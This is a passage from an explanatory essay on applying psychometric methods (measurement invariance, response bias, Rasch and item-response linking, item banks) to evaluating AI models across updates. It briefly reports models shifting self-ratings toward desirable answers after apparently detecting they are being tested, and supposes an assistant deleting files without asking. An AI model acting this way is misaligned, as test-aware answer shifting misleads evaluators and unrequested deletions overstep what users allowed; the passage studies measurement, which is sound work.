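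Judge models can also change in intercept or loading. Zhang and Yang's newer Qwen judge, which was uniformly more lenient, differed from the older version mainly in its intercept. Their newer Gemma judge, which spread weak and strong proposals further apart, had a steeper loading.

### Four levels of invariance

Wu and colleagues describe four levels, each adding a condition to the one before:

| Level | What must be equal | What a team can then compare |
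|---|---|---|
| Configural | The number of latent variables, and which items belong to each | The broad structure of the answers |
| Metric, or weak | Also the loadings | How latent variables relate to each other, such as whether caution goes with wordiness |
| Scalar, or strong | Also the intercepts | Average latent values, such as whether caution has risen |
| Strict | Also the error variances | Also decisions about single respondents, such as who passes a threshold |

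A team that wants to know whether an assistant has become more cautious therefore needs scalar invariance. Older studies often didn't check for it. Wu and colleagues cite a 2000 review in which 99% of invariance studies in applied psychology tested the loadings but only 12% tested the intercepts.

Researchers disagree about whether strict invariance is also necessary. Wu and colleagues think it is, and so did Meredith, who was concerned with fairness in hiring and admissions. The requirement seems too demanding for comparing averages, because errors average out to zero whether they are large or small. It matters more when a score has to pass a threshold. Suppose two equally good versions both have an expected score of 72, the pass mark is 75, and the errors are normally distributed. If the error has a standard deviation of 2 points for one version and 6 for the other, the first passes 7%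 of the time and the second 31%.

### Running the test

To compare groups, a researcher fits a series of factor models, each stricter than the last:

1. Fit the same structure to both groups, but let the loadings, intercepts and error variances differ. If this model fits badly, stop.
2. Make the loadings equal and see how much worse the fit becomes.
3. Make the intercepts equal as well.
4. Make the error variances equal as well.

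If the fit becomes clearly worse at one step, invariance fails at that level. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) gives a complete example in which language models simulated men and women answering a questionnaire. Chi-square measures the total mismatch between the factor model and the data. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the factor model fits than a model in which the items are unrelated, and its best value is 1.

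| Factor model | Chi-square | Degrees of freedom | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 1,114 | 520 | 0.954 |
| Equal loadings | 1,151 | 539 | 0.953 |
| Equal intercepts | 1,424 | 558 | 0.932 |
| Equal error variances | 1,455 | 583 | 0.931 |

Requiring equal loadings hardly changed the CFI, but requiring equal intercepts raised chi-square by 273 for only 19 extra constraints and lowered the CFI by 0.021. The study describes this as limited evidence for scalar invariance and counts its hypothesis as supported, which seems generous. By the usual criteria scalar invariance failed, so comparing the simulated men's and women's averages would be unsafe. The good result at the last step doesn't change this, because that factor model still includes the equal intercepts that had already failed.

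To compare occasions, the researcher has the same respondents answer twice. One factor model covers both occasions, with the same sequence of constraints, and allows for a person who reads an item oddly the first time probably doing so again. In *The mediating role of psychological entitlement*, college students answered three questionnaires in three waves. No step lowered the CFI by more than 0.003, so the researchers then analysed the students' scores over time.

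### How much worse is too much

On one of the students' questionnaires, about prosocial behaviour, making the intercepts equal raised chi-square by 51 for 10 extra constraints, a rise that chance alone would almost never produce. A researcher using chi-square would have rejected scalar invariance, but one using the CFI would have accepted it.

The two criteria give different results because chi-square is proportional to the sample size minus one. Suppose nine extra constraints add 0.02 to the misfit per respondent. Chi-square then rises by about 4 with 200 respondents and by about 40 with 2,000, while significance at the 5% level requires a rise of 16.9. A researcher with a very large sample will therefore reject invariance over trivial differences, and one with 30 AI systems may miss serious ones. Wu and colleagues add that a non-significant result is only weak evidence that the parameters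 are equal.

Most researchers therefore look at changes in fit indices. Wu and colleagues recommend treating a fall of more than 0.01 in the CFI as a failure. Many also use the RMSEA, which measures misfit relative to degrees of freedom, and allow it to rise by up to 0.015. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) doubles both limits when testing loadings. Meade, Johnson and Braddy found that a CFI limit of 0.002 generally worked well in simulations (*Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*). The questionnaire about prosocial behaviour would fail by that standard.

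None of these limits works everywhere. *Dynamic Measurement Invariance Cutoffs for Two-Group Fit Index Differences* reviews evidence that the common limits don't generalise well, and *Fit Index Criteria for Multisample SEM with Ordinal Data* warns that limits derived from continuous data often don't work properly with rating scales, the format of most questionnaires. Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, argues that researchers often fail to test the configural model properly, although every later step depends on it. The choice of criterion may also affect the conclusion. Putnick and Bornstein (2016), in *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting*, found that studies reporting fit indices also tended to report higher levels of invariance.

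Reporting how far the intercepts shifted, in scale points, is more useful than reporting a pass or a fail. If the average rating fell by 0.8 points, an intercept shift of 0.05 hardly matters, but a shift of 0.5 could account for most of the fall.

### When only some items have moved

Full scalar invariance often fails because of a few items. The researcher can then let those items' intercepts differ and base the comparison on the others, which is called partial invariance. Putnick and Bornstein found partial invariance in about a third of published tests. *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* (2017) requires at least two equal intercepts per latent variable.

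It is hard to know which items have shifted. Suppose a questionnaire measures caution with four equally good items, and after an update the average response to two of them rises by 0.4 points while the average response to the other two does not change. Caution may be unchanged while the first two intercepts rose, or caution may have risen while the other two intercepts fell. Both explanations fit the scores equally well. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* lists the assumptions that researchers use to choose between such explanations, which are that only a minority of the items has shifted and that most respondents have shifted in the same direction. The first assumption is riskier for AI systems than for people because retraining can affect a model's answers to every item at once. Anchor items help only if the team has an independent reason to trust them.

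If every item shifts together, the test can miss the problem. Suppose all the items have the same loading and an update lowers every intercept by 0.8 points. A fall in caution would produce the same scores, so the factor model still fits well but attributes the change to caution, and the team reports a decline that did not happen.

### Real change, a moved scale and a changed concept

Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager met these problems in 1976 in surveys of organisations before and after a reform. Schmitt, Pulakos and Lieblein (1984), in *Comparison of Three Techniques to Assess Group-Level Beta and Gamma Change*, quote their definitions of three types of change:

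- **Alpha change** is a change in the thing measured, with the scale and the concept both constant.
- **Beta change** means that the respondent has recalibrated the scale, so the same state now gets a different rating.
- **Gamma change** means that the respondent now understands the concept itself differently.

Suppose an assistant refuses 10% of requests and gives itself 2 out of 5 on "I often refuse requests". After an update it gives itself 3. If it now refuses 20% and would still have rated 10% as a 2, this is alpha change. If it still refuses 10% but now has a lower threshold for "often", this is beta change. If it has begun to count warnings and partial answers as refusals, this is gamma change.

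In *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change*, Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson (1980) accept a difference as alpha change only after ruling out gamma and beta change. This order makes sense because scores can't be compared directly if the concept being measured has changed (gamma change) or the scale has changed (beta change).

Beta change is easy to recognise in medicine, where researchers call such effects response shift. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) describes a patient who rates back pain at 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. After suffering the extreme pain of renal colic, the patient rates the same back pain at 3. The paper also recounts a 1979 study in which people rated themselves as more dogmatic after a course meant to reduce dogmatism, although interviews suggested that the course had helped. The participants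 had probably adopted a stricter standard. The study's researchers proposed a "then-test", in which people rate their earlier selves after the course, so that both ratings use the new standard.

People may misremember their earlier selves, but a team with stored transcripts can avoid that problem by asking the new version of a system to rate unlabelled transcripts from both versions. This is much like having a new judge rescore archived answers, and it has the same limits. The ratings use one standard, but they are now judgements of transcripts, and the new version may favour its own style.

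The three types roughly match the levels of invariance. A change in structure suggests gamma change, and a change in intercepts suggests beta change. If both are stable and the average latent value moves, the change is alpha. Researchers disagree about loadings. Schmitt and colleagues treat a change in loadings as beta change, whereas *Response shift after coronary revascularization* treats it as "reprioritization", meaning that part of the concept has become more or less important to the patient. Different methods can also lead to different conclusions from the same data. When Schmitt and colleagues applied three methods to 110 students' ratings of a teacher around the time of an exam, two gave reasonably similar conclusions and the third did not. A team should therefore report which parameters changed, because the label alone is ambiguous.

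### The failed five-factor structure

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to check invariance between people and AI models. It covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all long superseded.

Their first experiment used a 50-item personality questionnaire with items worded in both directions, such as "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted". They flipped the scores on the reversed items, then subtracted each respondent's average on those items from their average on the others. The difference, which they call agree bias, is zero for someone who answers consistently. It averaged close to zero in about a million people, but was 0.6 points for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the model with the largest bias. GPT-4's bias was high but within the human range, since 11% of people had a bias at least as large.

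The second experiment used the BFI-2, a 60-item questionnaire on which people's answers fall into five groups, one for each "Big Five" personality trait. Sühr and colleagues asked each AI model to answer as 100 different characters, and none of the models' answers showed the five groups clearly. For GPT-4, the CFI of the five-factor model was at most 0.58, below the conventional threshold of 0.95. Cronbach's alpha for GPT-4 averaged at least 0.90, so a team that checked only reliability would have thought the questionnaire worked well.

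The low CFI is weaker evidence of a problem than it seems, because people's answers to the shorter questionnaire reached only 0.71 on a similar factor model. People and AI models differed more clearly on a factor model that divided each trait into three parts and included a general tendency to agree. It fitted people's BFI-2 answers acceptably or nearly so, but the calculation found no solution for the AI models' answers.

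Sühr and colleagues could not compare loadings or intercepts between groups because no factor model fitted the AI answers. The conclusion is also limited because differences between the characters show how a model plays roles, which may have little to do with how it behaves by default. When Sühr and colleagues left the characters out, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the same answer to most items every time, even at a temperature of 1, but factor analysis needs answers that vary.

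### Response bias in 56 models

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, treated each of 56 AI models as one respondent rather than using characters. They used a 300-item Big Five questionnaire and 24 measures of risk preference, and compared the models with large human samples.

Their method depends on having items that point in opposite directions. A forward item for neuroticism is "I worry about things", and a reverse item is "I keep my cool". Meyer and colleagues assume that each response combines the trait, θ, with a response bias, b, which is a tendency to choose high or low answers whatever the item is about. On a scale with midpoint m, the expected averages are

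forward items: θ + b

reverse items: (2m − θ) + b.

The correlation between respondents' forward and reverse averages is negative if they differ mainly in the trait, because a higher trait level raises the forward average and lowers the reverse one. It is positive if they differ mainly in bias, which moves both averages in the same direction. Across the five traits, the correlation ranged from −0.82 to −0.69 in people and from 0.61 to 0.81 in AI models.

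Under these assumptions, the share of the variation due to bias is (1 + correlation)/2. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 in people and 0.68 in AI models, which gives shares of 9% and 84%. Across all five traits, bias accounted for 9% to 16% of the variation between people and 81% to 90% between models.

These percentages describe only differences between respondents and leave out random error. The models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint, and this low variation made bias's share of the differences larger. Five models gave the same answer to every item, but without them bias's share would still be about 78% to 87%.

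The panel is a bigger reason for caution. It included 46 open models, half of them with about 7.5 billion parameters or fewer, but only ten commercial models, which were too few for a separate estimate. Across the measures with items in both directions, the average size of the bias was 0.48 for the open models, 0.23 for the commercial ones and 0.09 for the average person. The 81% to 90% range therefore shouldn't be applied to leading commercial assistants, although their bias still matters.

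Bias also inflated reliability. On measures with few or no reverse items, alpha for the AI models ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced measures, the average correlation between items fell to about zero. Across 29 measures, the share of reverse items had a correlation of −0.95 with internal consistency in the models, compared with −0.41 in people. A high alpha on a questionnaire with few or no reverse items may therefore reflect only a model's tendency to choose high numbers.

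The same problem affects tests of behaviour. If the risky gamble is always option B, a model biased towards the letter B will appear to favour risk. In the gambling study described earlier, Claude Opus 5's apparent attitude to risk shifted when the researchers swapped the two options. Putting the risky option first in half the problems corrects for this.

### A false drop of 0.8 points

For a single respondent, Meyer and colleagues estimate the trait and the bias as

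trait = m + (forward average − reverse average)/2

bias = (forward average + reverse average)/2 − m.

Suppose an assistant answers a questionnaire about caution on a five-point scale, so m is 3. Before an update, it averages 4.2 on forward items such as "I check before I act" and 3.8 on reverse items such as "I act first and check later". It agrees with both, which is inconsistent. After the update, the averages are 3.4 and 3.0.

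| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward average | 4.2 | 3.4 | −0.8 |
| Reverse average | 3.8 | 3.0 | −0.8 |
| Trait estimate | 3 + 0.4/2 = 3.2 | 3 + 0.4/2 = 3.2 | 0 |
| Bias estimate | 8.0/2 − 3 = 1.0 | 6.4/2 − 3 = 0.2 | −0.8 |

The assistant describes itself as being as cautious as before and has only become less inclined to agree. A questionnaire with only forward items would show a 0.8-point drop in caution, and one with only reverse items would show a 0.8-point rise, from 2.2 to 3.0 after flipping the scores. With four forward items for every reverse item, the false drop would be 0.48 points, and it would be zero only with equal numbers of forward and reverse items.

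This is beta change, the kind that the invariance test can miss. On the forward-only questionnaire, every item falls by the same amount, as it would if caution had declined. Reverse items reveal the shift because they move in the opposite direction from what a decline in caution would produce. Meredith argued that biased items probably depend on a latent variable that the test was never meant to measure, and a tendency to agree fits that description.

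Sühr and colleagues' agree bias is twice Meyer and colleagues' b, so GPT-4's agree bias of 0.6 in 2023 corresponds to a b of 0.3. Before its update, the invented assistant was far more biased than GPT-4, and afterwards it was slightly less biased.

The trait estimate has a margin of error too. Suppose the questionnaire has ten forward and ten reverse items, and the changes on single items have a standard deviation of 0.8 within each set. The standard error of the change in either the trait or the bias estimate is then about 0.18 points, so the fall in bias is clear, but the true change in the trait could be anything from about −0.35 to 0.35.

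The method also leaves some distortions in place. A model that gives whichever answer sounds better will agree with "I check before I act" and disagree with the reverse item, just as a cautious model would. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that this social desirability bias would appear as trait variation. The bias can be large. Contreras cites work in which models' self-ratings moved towards the desirable end by up to 1.2 standard deviations as they answered more items, apparently because they had detected that they were being tested. An update that made an assistant better at recognising tests could therefore raise its trait estimate without making it more cautious.

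### One system and two versions

Lin describes stability across model updates as a check with no parallel in classical psychometrics. Tests of invariance across occasions are similar, but they use many people who all go through the same event, while a company with one assistant has only one respondent before the update and one after.

Two respondents are too few for a factor model, which works from correlations between items across respondents. Any two items on which they differ correlate at exactly 1 or −1, so the loadings can't be estimated. No published study appears to have tested successive versions of one AI system at every level of invariance, from configural to strict. Sühr and colleagues compared AI models with people and had to stop at the first level, and the study with simulated men and women did not compare versions.

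A company can still make several narrower checks with two versions:

- **Balanced items.** Forward and reverse items, or options in both orders, separate the trait from response bias as in the worked example.
- **Item-by-item changes.** Repeated runs of each item show whether a few items moved much more than the rest. They don't show whether those items changed their meaning or the assistant really changed in those areas.
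- **A second questionnaire.** If only one of two questionnaires shows a change, the questionnaire may be responsible. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3.5's economic score on the Political Compass was further right in Spanish than in English, but this difference was absent on another political test.
- **Behaviour.** If self-rated caution stays at 3.2 while the assistant starts deleting files without asking, the rating no longer means what it did.

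Other questions require data from many systems. Meyer and colleagues' figure of 81% to 90%, for example, describes variation between models. A full invariance test across an update would need perhaps a hundred or more reasonably distinct systems, each tested before and after its own update. It would show how the items usually behave across updates, but a particular assistant could still be an exception.

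A team that needs many respondents from one system could treat each answer as a respondent. This is more promising than having the system play different characters, which produces more variation but makes the test about role-play. Repeated runs are unsuitable because they differ mostly by chance and sometimes not at all. Judges could rate 500 answers from each version for accuracy, caution and several other qualities, and the team could test whether the ratings have the same structure, loadings and intercepts in both versions. Because both versions would answer the same prompts, the team should pair the answers, as in a test across occasions. The result would concern the quality of single answers, not the assistant's general disposition, but an evaluation that already uses judges would need little extra data.

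Comparing models sometimes requires less than scalar invariance. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models scenarios in which both options were defensible but reflected different cultural values. The models' ranking stayed much the same across roles, topics, languages and temperatures, even when their scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. A buyer choosing between models could use that ranking, but a company that tracks only its own assistant has no ranking to use, and a shift that large would obscure most of the changes it wants to detect.

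## Keeping one scale when the test itself changes

The comparisons between releases described earlier kept the test items fixed. Over several years an evaluator usually can't do that, because tests wear out.

The most visible cause is saturation, when the best systems all score close to a benchmark's ceiling and the differences between them are no larger than chance would produce. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used text benchmarks, and more often in older ones. They compared the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with its standard error, which they calculated using the square root of the number of items, so a test of 10,000 items counts as a test of 100. On such a test, scores of 90% and 87% are less than one standard error apart, but using all 10,000 items would put them more than six apart. When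 Akhtar and colleagues used the full number, the benchmarks' order hardly changed, but only 18% stayed in the same one of five saturation categories. The exact share of saturated benchmarks is therefore uncertain. The finding that private test items give little protection is also uncertain, because only four of the 60 benchmarks had them.

Items can also leak into training data, so that a system recalls the answers instead of working them out. Testers also have to add items when a system gains new abilities. The 200 safety questions from May can't measure how carefully the invented assistant uses a tool that it gained in July.

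### The Rasch model

Once the items change, the same percentage no longer stands for the same ability. The Rasch model, which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960, separates the two. It gives each system an ability θ and each item a difficulty b, and the probability that the system passes the item is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

This is the many-facet model from the section on raters, without the rater term. "Ability" can be any latent variable, including caution. The probability of passing depends only on θ − b. A system passes 50% of the time when θ equals b, 73% when θ is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher.

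The invented assistant passed 78% of its items in May. If those items were all equally difficult, its ability was 1.27 units above their difficulty. If the team replaced them with items one unit harder, an unchanged assistant would pass 57%, an apparent fall of 21 points.

The Rasch model is useful when systems have answered different items. It adds little when all systems take the same test. Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025) reports that Rasch ability estimates on a fixed test are effectively identical to ordinary leaderboard scores.

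The Rasch model's main simplification is to assume that every item separates strong systems from weak ones equally sharply. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested this assumption on eight safety benchmarks with up to 192 AI models and rejected it on all eight. They preferred a model that multiplies θ − b by a second number for each item, its discrimination. (Item response theory is the family of statistical models that includes both.) But discrimination is hard to estimate. On one benchmark, they fitted the model to half of the AI models and picked the 25 items with the highest estimated discrimination. In the other half, those items kept only 28% of it. Statistical priors, which pull extreme estimates towards typical values, raised this to 68%. A team with few systems may therefore do better with the Rasch model, even though it fits worse.

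### Linking through anchor items

A Rasch scale has no natural zero, since adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A common convention puts zero at the average ability of the systems tested. If a team calibrates the old form on last year's systems and the new form on this year's, the two zeros will differ. Linking means finding the conversion between the two scales.

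Anchor items appear unchanged on both forms. Suppose five anchors have an average difficulty of 0.0 on the old scale and −0.5 on the new one. If the items still work as before, they look easier only because this year's average system is 0.5 units more able. The team therefore adds 0.5 to every new ability and difficulty, so a new system with an ability of 1.0 has an ability of 1.5 on the old scale.

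The averages may hide something, however:

| Anchor | Difficulty, old scale | Difficulty, new scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| B | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| C | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| D | 0.5 | −1.6 | −2.1 |
| E | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Anchor D has leaked. The other four anchors moved by only −0.1 on average, so D looks 2.0 units easier than it should. Averaged over five anchors, this makes the correction 2.0/5 = 0.4 units too large and overstates every newer system's ability by that amount. The correction should be 0.1, which puts the new system's ability on the old scale at 1.1, not 1.5. On an old item with a difficulty of 0, the team would expect this system to pass 82% of the time, when the true figure is 75%.

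### Finding the bad anchor

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if it is easier or harder for one group or version than for another of equal overall ability. In the terms of the previous section, its intercept has shifted. To find DIF, the team makes a provisional link and checks how far each anchor lies from its old difficulty. After the team adds 0.5, D is 1.6 units too easy and the other four look 0.3 to 0.5 units too hard. D helped to set that correction, so part of its shift now appears in the other four. The team drops the worst anchor, links again and repeats the check. The new correction is 0.1, which leaves the other four within 0.1 of their old difficulties and D 2.0 units too easy.

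Using the median difference instead of the average would also have limited the error. The median is −0.2, which gives a correction only 0.1 too large.

Real estimates are noisier than these. If each calibration uses 20 systems and about half of them pass each anchor, the difference between an anchor's two estimated difficulties has a standard error of about 0.6 units. A shift of 2.0 would stand out, but one of 0.5 would not. A link through five such anchors would have a standard error of almost 0.3.

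As with shifted questionnaire items, the check finds only the anchors that disagree with the rest. If three of the five had leaked by similar amounts, the two good ones would look faulty, so the team needs other evidence, such as whether an item's answer has appeared online. DIF can also have causes other than leaks, as with the invented test's items about the patched software flaw, which need a corrected answer key.

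None of this can be done with total scores alone. This is why Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, argue that evaluators should routinely publish results for each item.

### How often difficulty shifts

The best recent evidence on DIF in AI tests comes from translated tests. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 models 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages and 400 questions from a broad knowledge test in seven. Most models do worse in Swahili than in English, so a raw comparison would make every Swahili item look harder. To allow for this, the researchers chose as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages. They used these anchors to link each language to English, then tested the remaining items one by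 one for DIF.

On the mathematics test, an average of 48.3% of the tested items differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions, ranging from 34% to 63% depending on the language. On the knowledge test, the average was 31.8%, with a high of 69% for Swahili. Among the items that failed the check, the typical shift would change a 50% chance of passing by about 38 percentage points. The leaked anchor in the example shifted by 2.0 units, which has the same effect, so its shift is no bigger than many that Dhar and colleagues found.

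These figures compare translations of a test, so they don't estimate how many anchors become unreliable in a year. Translation rewords every item, whereas an anchor keeps its wording from one occasion to the next, and translation has no equivalent of a leak. The figures also come from models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. But they do show that an item's difficulty depends on the setting, and that so many items can shift at once that a handful of unchecked anchors would be a poor basis for a link. The study also gives some support to the simpler model for linking. The ranking of items by difficulty agreed moderately across the languages of the mathematics test (0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the ranking by discrimination agreed much less (0.19).

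### Linking through systems that took both forms

A team can also link two forms by giving both to the same systems. If several pinned versions average 0.9 on the old scale and 0.4 on the new one, the correction is again 0.5. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* with more than 3,000 models that had answered every item. They divided the items into sets of at least 100, calibrated each set separately, and used the models to put the sets on one scale.

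Systems used as links can be unreliable, just as anchors can. A model trained on the old form's answers will score better on that form than on the new one, so the link will make the new form seem harder than it is. Providers also retire pinned versions. Models with published weights are safer links because the team can keep a copy.

*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) proposes a similar longitudinal leaderboard, but links its versions through shared tasks. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had replaced the six benchmarks on its leaderboard with harder ones, so scores on the two versions could not be compared. Federiakin suggests breaking the benchmarks into separate tasks and giving any task that appears in both versions the same difficulty and discrimination in each. The models' abilities would then be on one scale, and later versions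 could be added in the same way.

Federiakin did not fit such a model, and the data may not allow it. The proposal relies on shared tasks from a benchmark called BIG-Bench, but Federiakin doesn't list it among the first version's six benchmarks. Linking the two versions would probably require AI models tested on both. A deeper problem is that a statistical model with a single general ability fitted the first version's scores badly, and Federiakin's attempts to improve it failed. Shared tasks can't put two tests on one scale if the tests measure different mixtures of abilities.

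### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI links whole benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. It treats each benchmark much as the Rasch model treats an item:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Because the scale has no natural zero or unit, Ho and colleagues give one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. (The published index rescales the result.)

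Models scored on more than one benchmark link those benchmarks to each other. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. An early model and a recent one may have no benchmark in common, but models in between connect them through a chain of shared benchmarks.

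One of the method's several assumptions is that a single number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues defend this simplification on practical grounds but acknowledge that it is false. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the fit was reasonably good, explaining 71% of the variation on average.

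The method also assumes that a benchmark's difficulty never changes, because its equation has no term for date. If a benchmark leaks and newer models score higher, the method will count some of that rise as capability. Since it uses total scores, it also can't check single items for DIF. Splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight without adding any data. The difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because few models yet do well enough on them to show where the curve rises.

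Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). They also tested whether the index could detect a sudden doubling in the pace of progress. In simulations it usually did so within two or three months, but it also showed an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. They therefore recommend using the index as a prompt for further investigation.

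A single scale is much harder to defend for safety. In the data from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, one factor explained only 47% of the differences between models, and a good fit required three. Models that scored well on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on a test of answering harmless requests that look harmful (correlations of −0.67 and −0.77). A team could not link a form made up mostly of harmful requests to one made up mostly of harmless ones, because a more restrictive assistant would score higher on the first and lower on the second. The team would have to keep two scales and link each separately.

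### The link between two versions of METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports a system's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for a task that the system has a 50% chance of completing. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, interpret this as item response theory with an outside scale, in which minutes of human work stand in for difficulty. A new version of the test still needs to be linked to the old one, even though both use this scale, because a task's difficulty for AI depends on more than its length. Using the 228 tasks of version 1.1, Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rose with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. Within it, a small change in a system's ability or in the mixture of tasks can change the system's horizon a lot.

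Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checked how well version 1.1 continues the scale of version 1.0. For the seven systems in Costa's records with results on both versions, Costa fitted a line to the new horizons against the old ones, with both measured in doublings. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version had multiplied every horizon by the same factor, so one correction would work for all of them. The slope was 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), so each doubling on version 1.0 corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on version 1.1. If one system's horizon was 16 times another's on the old version, it would be about 28 times as long on the new.

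If horizons doubled every seven months on version 1.0, the same progress would appear as a doubling every 5.8 months on version 1.1. An analyst who joined the two series, using version 1.0 results for early systems and version 1.1 results for later ones, could mistake part of the difference between the versions for faster progress.

With only seven common systems, the conversion is also very uncertain. Across the interval for the slope, the seven months convert to anywhere from 5.0 to 6.9 months. The uncertainty grows for systems whose horizons are further from the average of those seven. For a system whose old horizon was five doublings above that average, the two ends of the interval give new horizons that differ by a factor of 3.6. Dropping one system at a time gave slopes between 1.126 and 1.275, so no single system produced the result, but all seven could still be unusual. The method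 also treats the old horizons as exact, and errors in them would tend to make the fitted line too flat.

Costa calculates that links of this size have an 80% chance of detecting that the slope differs from 1 only when the difference is around 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take roughly 23 to 31 common systems, assuming the same noise and spread of abilities. Choosing systems that range from weak to strong could reduce that number, because seven such systems would be far more useful than seven of similar ability.

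In a second comparison, whether two tests appeared to differ by a simple shift depended on the scale used for the scores. Costa linked MMLU to its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, using six models. A slope of 1 would mean a simple shift. The slope was 0.976 with scores expressed as log odds, the Rasch model's scale, but 1.312 with percentages and 1.984 with the logarithms of the percentages. Log odds are a natural choice for scores that can't go above 100%, but six models are too few to confirm that they are the right one. MMLU-Pro also has more demanding questions and different answer options, so the two tests may not measure quite the same thing.

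### Item banks

An item bank is a large pool of test items with known difficulties. An evaluator can draw a different test from it each time, retire items that leak or become too easy, and calibrate new items against those that remain, so no single test has to stay in use for years.

An item bank also allows shorter tests. An item is most informative when the system has an even chance of passing it, so adaptive testing re-estimates the system's ability after each answer and uses that estimate to pick the next item. Li and colleagues recovered models' abilities on a 5,600-item bank fairly closely using about 41 items on average. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed only about ten on several safety benchmarks. Such short tests are better for comparing very different models than for tracking one assistant. Ten ideally chosen Rasch items would leave a standard error of 0.63 units, or about 11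 percentage points for an assistant with a 78% pass rate. Items that distinguish more sharply between ability levels would reduce that error, but a 4-point drop would still be easy to miss.

The language-learning company Duolingo uses an item bank of this kind to test people. In *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026) describe four quarterly calibrations of its English test, each with tens of thousands of items and hundreds of thousands of test-takers. They calibrate each quarter separately and link it to one reference quarter. Before linking, they discard anchors with unstable estimates, then repeatedly drop the worst-fitting tenth. They repeat the link for 200 plausible sets of item values so that later results reflect uncertainty about the link. The average ability estimated for each quarter was within 0.08 units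 of the estimate from a single analysis of the whole year.

Their method tolerates changes in the difficulty of anchor items, provided the changes roughly cancel out. It is reasonable to hope they will when some items become slightly easier for people and others slightly harder. But changes caused by leaks into training data don't cancel out, because they all make newer systems look better.

Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to language models in *Growing Pains*. When a new benchmark is added, they estimate its item values while holding those of all earlier anchors fixed, which keeps old results on the same scale without retesting old models. With 100 anchors per benchmark, they predicted full scores to within 2 to 3 percentage points on average. That may be accurate enough for a leaderboard, but not for detecting the invented assistant's 4-point drop. The method was only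 slightly better than drawing 100 random questions. On one set of benchmarks, its predicted ranking of models correlated with the true ranking at 0.94, compared with 0.91 for random questions, and on another set both reached 0.98.

Habba and colleagues simulated time passing by adding existing benchmarks in random order, so their anchors had no chance to leak between steps. In real use, an anchor's fixed value becomes wrong if the anchor leaks, so the bank needs regular DIF checks and a supply of unpublished items to replace any that leak. Adaptive testing makes leaks more likely because it repeatedly uses the most informative items.

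The shortage of systems is harder to solve. On one of their two sets of benchmarks, Habba and colleagues got unstable results with 25 reference models and reliable ones only with about 100. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn that AI data have far fewer test-takers, far more items, and abilities that may bunch together, unlike the human data for which the standard estimation methods were built. The shortage is worst at the top of the scale, where only a few systems may be able to pass a new, difficult item. Duolingo's procedure also assumes that nobody takes the test in more than one quarter, whereas an AI bank would keep reusing the same reference systems.

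A shared bank could still make sense for a group of laboratories or a public institute, which could test a hundred systems and keep the items private. When a company with one assistant changes its safety test, it has the simpler option of running the last few pinned versions on both the old and new forms. It can then compare those versions directly on the new form and use their results on both forms to roughly convert older results. The company has to run these tests before it retires any of the versions, because a retired version can't answer new questions. If only the judge changes, stored answers are enough.

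## Do methods built for people transfer to AI systems?

Psychologists and examiners built item banks, like most of the methods in the earlier sections, for human beings. The argument over whether such methods work on AI systems mixes three claims:

- **Human questionnaires transfer.** An item would then measure in a model what it measures in a person.
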